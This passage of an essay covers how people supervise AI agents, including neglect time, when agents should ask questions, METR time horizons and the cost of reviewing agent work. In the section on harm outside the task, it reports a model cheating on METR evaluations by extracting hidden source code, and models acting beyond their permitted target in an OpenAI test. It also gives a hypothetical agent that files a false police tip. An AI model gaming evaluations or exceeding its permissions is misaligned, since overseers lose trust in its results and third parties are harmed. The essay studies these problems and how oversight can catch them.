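People also differ in how they supervise the same agent. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people each doing 20 tasks with an agent that operated a web browser. Some rarely stepped in. Others made brief corrections and handed control back, alternated with the agent throughout, or took over near the end and finished the task themselves.

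On the ten tasks that everyone did, the agent acted for 93 seconds on average and the person for 24. Treating these as neglect and interaction times would give a fan-out of nearly five, but much of the 93 seconds was probably not free time, because people had to watch the agent to catch its mistakes as they happened.

Guo and colleagues then trained models to predict when a user would step in. Users rated agents that used these predictions 36.8% more useful. However, the models don't predict when a user should step in. The novices who supervised the tunnel robot stepped in early and gained little by it.

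People also may not know what they want until they see what the agent does. Some of Guo and colleagues' participants asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and realised they cared about the brand only once the agent chose one. Neglect time depends on a threshold for acceptable performance, and these users had not settled on one when they handed over the task.

### Waits that are too short to use

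Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to a later study by Anthropic, so what they do while it runs matters. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work. They sometimes caught a mistake, such as an agent looking in the wrong folder, but watching often felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven mentioned using their phones or social media. Participants found it hard to plan the wait because they couldn't predict how long it would last.

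Switching between tasks takes up a larger share of a short wait. If a programmer needs a minute to get into another task and a minute to get back to the agent, a 30-minute run leaves 28 minutes for the other task, while ten three-minute runs leave only 10 minutes in total, although the agent is unattended for just as long.

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat window that helps users work on the task while they wait for the agent. It can read the agent's conversation and progress, points out decisions the agent has made without instructions, and suggests other directions to explore. Sixteen people built a web app and generated a video, with and without Sidecar. With it, they switched away from the task less, felt less distracted and noticed gaps in their own instructions, but they also reported a higher mental workload. Users who spend the wait this way can improve their instructions,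 but they give up the free time that neglect tolerance is supposed to measure.

### When should an agent ask?

Several agents may need the same person's help at once and have to queue for it, as robots do. One agent writing a sales report may need to know which time zone defines a business day, while another building a checkout page needs to know whether customers can combine two discounts. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this situation mathematically. In each period, an agent can search existing records for the missing fact or work on parts of the task that don't depend on it. It can also send the person a question and carry on while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

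Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Let p be the chance that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If each search fails, the chances for the next three are 21%, 14% and 8%. Eventually, interrupting the person is better than searching again.

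Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because searching takes time away from that work, while the agent can keep working as it waits for an answer. They also show that scoring each agent's question separately can't always identify the best one to answer first, because the best choice depends on all the questions waiting.

Their own rule estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, its average cost was 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a trial with real language-model agents.

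The savings in an office could be smaller, because the model assumes that the system knows p and α, that every answer is correct, and that an agent knows what information it lacks. An agent that wrongly treats midnight in London as the end of the business day won't ask about time zones.

### METR's time horizon is a different measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure called the time horizon, which is easy to mistake for neglect time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. To estimate it, METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

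METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures task difficulty and doesn't show how long an agent can act by itself. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* nevertheless describes it as the time a system can work before it needs human intervention. An agent's time horizon can be longer or shorter than the time it can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person three hours in 40 minutes. Another agent might sort email unattended for weeks, although each message would take a person only a few seconds. METR would count this as many short tasks rather than one long one.

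Metavert's table of METR's values, from October 2026, includes these three models. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |

METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable, because its task set contained very few tasks that long. Companies have also released stronger models since. METR's next update, published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks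 where software could check the answer, but were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

Even the 80% horizon allows one failure in five. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, but a similar curve drawn through the two Mythos values would put it at about three and a half minutes. This extrapolation is very rough, but it shows how much a stricter limit can shorten the horizon, as it does safe intervals.

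Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Harm outside the task

A high score doesn't always mean an agent did the task properly. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

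An agent can also make progress on its task while doing harm elsewhere. Suppose a developer tests how well an agent fills in web forms, and the agent submits an invented tip about a crime to a real police website. The agent scores well because it filled in the form correctly, but the police may spend hours investigating a crime that never happened.

A neglect curve for the assigned task wouldn't show the false tip, because submitting it doesn't slow the task down. More frequent checks wouldn't reliably prevent it, because an agent can submit a form in a second and a supervisor who checks every five minutes will usually be too late. The developer could prevent it by running the test on copies of websites, with no internet access, which limits what the unattended agent can do rather than how long it runs.

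A less drastic option is to require approval only for irreversible actions. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, about 0.8% of the actions that customers' agents took appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions an hour would need one or two approvals an hour instead of 200, and the person might then read each request properly. Agents whose whole job is sending emails would need far more approvals. The software also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. In this study, Claude classified them.

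In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) likewise want people to concentrate their attention just before actions that are consequential or hard to reverse. They examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described an agent's access to tools, and 37 clearly described how the system recorded the agent's actions. Only six were clear about where a person or rule could stop the agent, and only two were clear about how to recover from a mistake. Companies may have controls they don't describe in public, so these numbers don't show how many agents lack them.

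Better models should also reduce the problem. OpenAI tested whether models given difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so 48% of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The test can't rule out rare violations or violations in situations it didn't cover.

### The cost of checking finished work

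A rescuer can usually see whether a robot has reached a doorway, but checking a thousand lines of new code may take much longer than asking for them did. That checking counts as interaction time. Suppose an agent works for 45 minutes after three minutes of instruction. Counting only the instruction gives a fan-out of 16. If the user also needs 30 minutes to review the result, the interaction time is 33 minutes and the fan-out drops to 2.4.

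Delegating may not save time even with one agent. Suppose the person could do the task in w minutes, the agent succeeds with probability p, and instructing it and reviewing its work take i and r minutes. If the agent fails, the person does the whole task by hand. Delegating then takes i + r + (1 − p)w minutes on average, so it saves time only if

i + r < pw.

For a task that would take the person 40 minutes, with an 80% chance of success, the limit is 32 minutes. Instruction and review take 33 minutes, just over the limit.

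METR's horizons are more useful here than as estimates of neglect time, because they relate p to w. The early Mythos model has an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, so on a task of that length it would save time if instruction and review took less than about two and a half hours. The real limit may be lower, because METR timed people who were new to the task, and someone who knows the code could probably do it faster.

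This calculation assumes that the review catches every failure. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people miss many failures. They ran three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants supervised three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the person and agent ended up with a wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts.

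The researchers then designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In the final study, participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely improved. The study had too few participants to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they had been with the old interface. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

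A faster review therefore raises fan-out whether or not it catches more errors. If the user in the example cuts the review from 30 minutes to 12, fan-out rises from 2.4 to 4, and the user finishes 2.2 times as many tasks an hour. If they still miss the same share of errors, they also accept 2.2 times as many faulty results an hour.
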